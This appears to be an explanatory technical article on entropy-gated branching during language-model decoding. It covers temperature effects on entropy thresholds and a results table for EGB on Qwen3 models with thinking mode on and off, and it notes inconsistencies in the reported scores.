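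Temperature can also distort the signal, because some programs measure entropy after applying it. A distribution of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80 nats at a temperature of 1 but only 0.48 at 0.6, a common setting for reasoning models. Under the 0.672 threshold, it would count as a fork at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.6. Measuring entropy before applying the temperature avoids this problem.

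Some commercial services return probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. This limit matters less for a model that usually gives its top two tokens 99% of the probability, but the omitted tokens can still hold a large share at the uncertain positions where a program would branch. LED cannot be used with these services because it needs access to the model's internal layers.

With a maximum width of five, an error of less than 0.1 in EDEN's normalised entropy (H/log V) changes the rounded number of branches by at most one. Evans and colleagues argue that EDEN tolerates rough estimates of entropy, and claim that an error this small never changes the number of branches. It can do so near a rounding boundary, where a true value of 0.29 gives one branch and an estimate of 0.31 gives two. At low entropy, a change of one determines whether the model branches at all.

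### Models that already backtrack

A reasoning model can search within a single text. It may try one method, write "wait", and switch to another, so it can recover from a wrong choice at a fork. This makes branching less useful, though the entropy may stay the same.

At fork B, forcing one attempt through each token raises the chance of success by 0.39 compared with two ordinary samples. Suppose the model learns to correct half of its failures later in the text, whichever token it chooses. The success rates after the two tokens then rise from 20% and 80% to 60% and 90%. The advantage of forcing both tokens falls to 0.10, while the entropy stays at 0.33 nats.

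Li and colleagues tested Entropy-Gated Branching (EGB) on Qwen3 models with and without thinking mode, which makes the models reason at length before answering. The questions came from practice exams for Level II of the Chartered Financial Analyst programme.

| Model and mode | Ordinary answer | Beam search | EGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, off | 39.8% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, on | 54.0% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
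| Qwen3-4B, off | 54.6% | 58.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, on | 69.3% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, off | 51.7% | 57.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, on | 68.8% | 70.4% | 73.0% |

EGB's average gain over an ordinary answer fell from 9.3 percentage points with thinking mode off to 2.4 with it on. For all three models, an ordinary answer with thinking mode on was more accurate than EGB with it off. This fits the idea that reasoning at length already provides much of the benefit of branching, though higher starting accuracy also leaves less room for improvement.

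With the largest model, EGB took about 280 seconds per question in thinking mode and 60 seconds without it. Li and colleagues don't report the time for an ordinary answer in thinking mode, so how much extra time the 4.2-point gain required is unknown.

The remaining gains are uncertain. Without thinking mode, every score except Qwen3-4B's with beam search matches a whole number of correct answers on a 176-question exam set, where 4.2 points is about seven questions. But five of the six search scores in thinking mode don't match a whole number out of 176, so those runs may have used different questions. Qwen3-4B's beam search score without thinking mode is also six points higher here than in the main results.

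### Evidence from larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Deng and colleagues compared models with 7 billion parameters, and the thinking-mode test used models with up to 8 billion. The largest model in the branching comparisons described here had 32 billion. Some early-stopping tests used larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B, but stopping a weak attempt is a different task from finding a good place to branch.

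Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on all tokens with reinforcement learning on only the 20% with the highest entropy. The restriction made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it raised average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 4.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. High-entropy tokens may therefore matter more in larger models, at least during training. Training the largest model on a random 20% of tokens would show how much of its gain depends on entropy.
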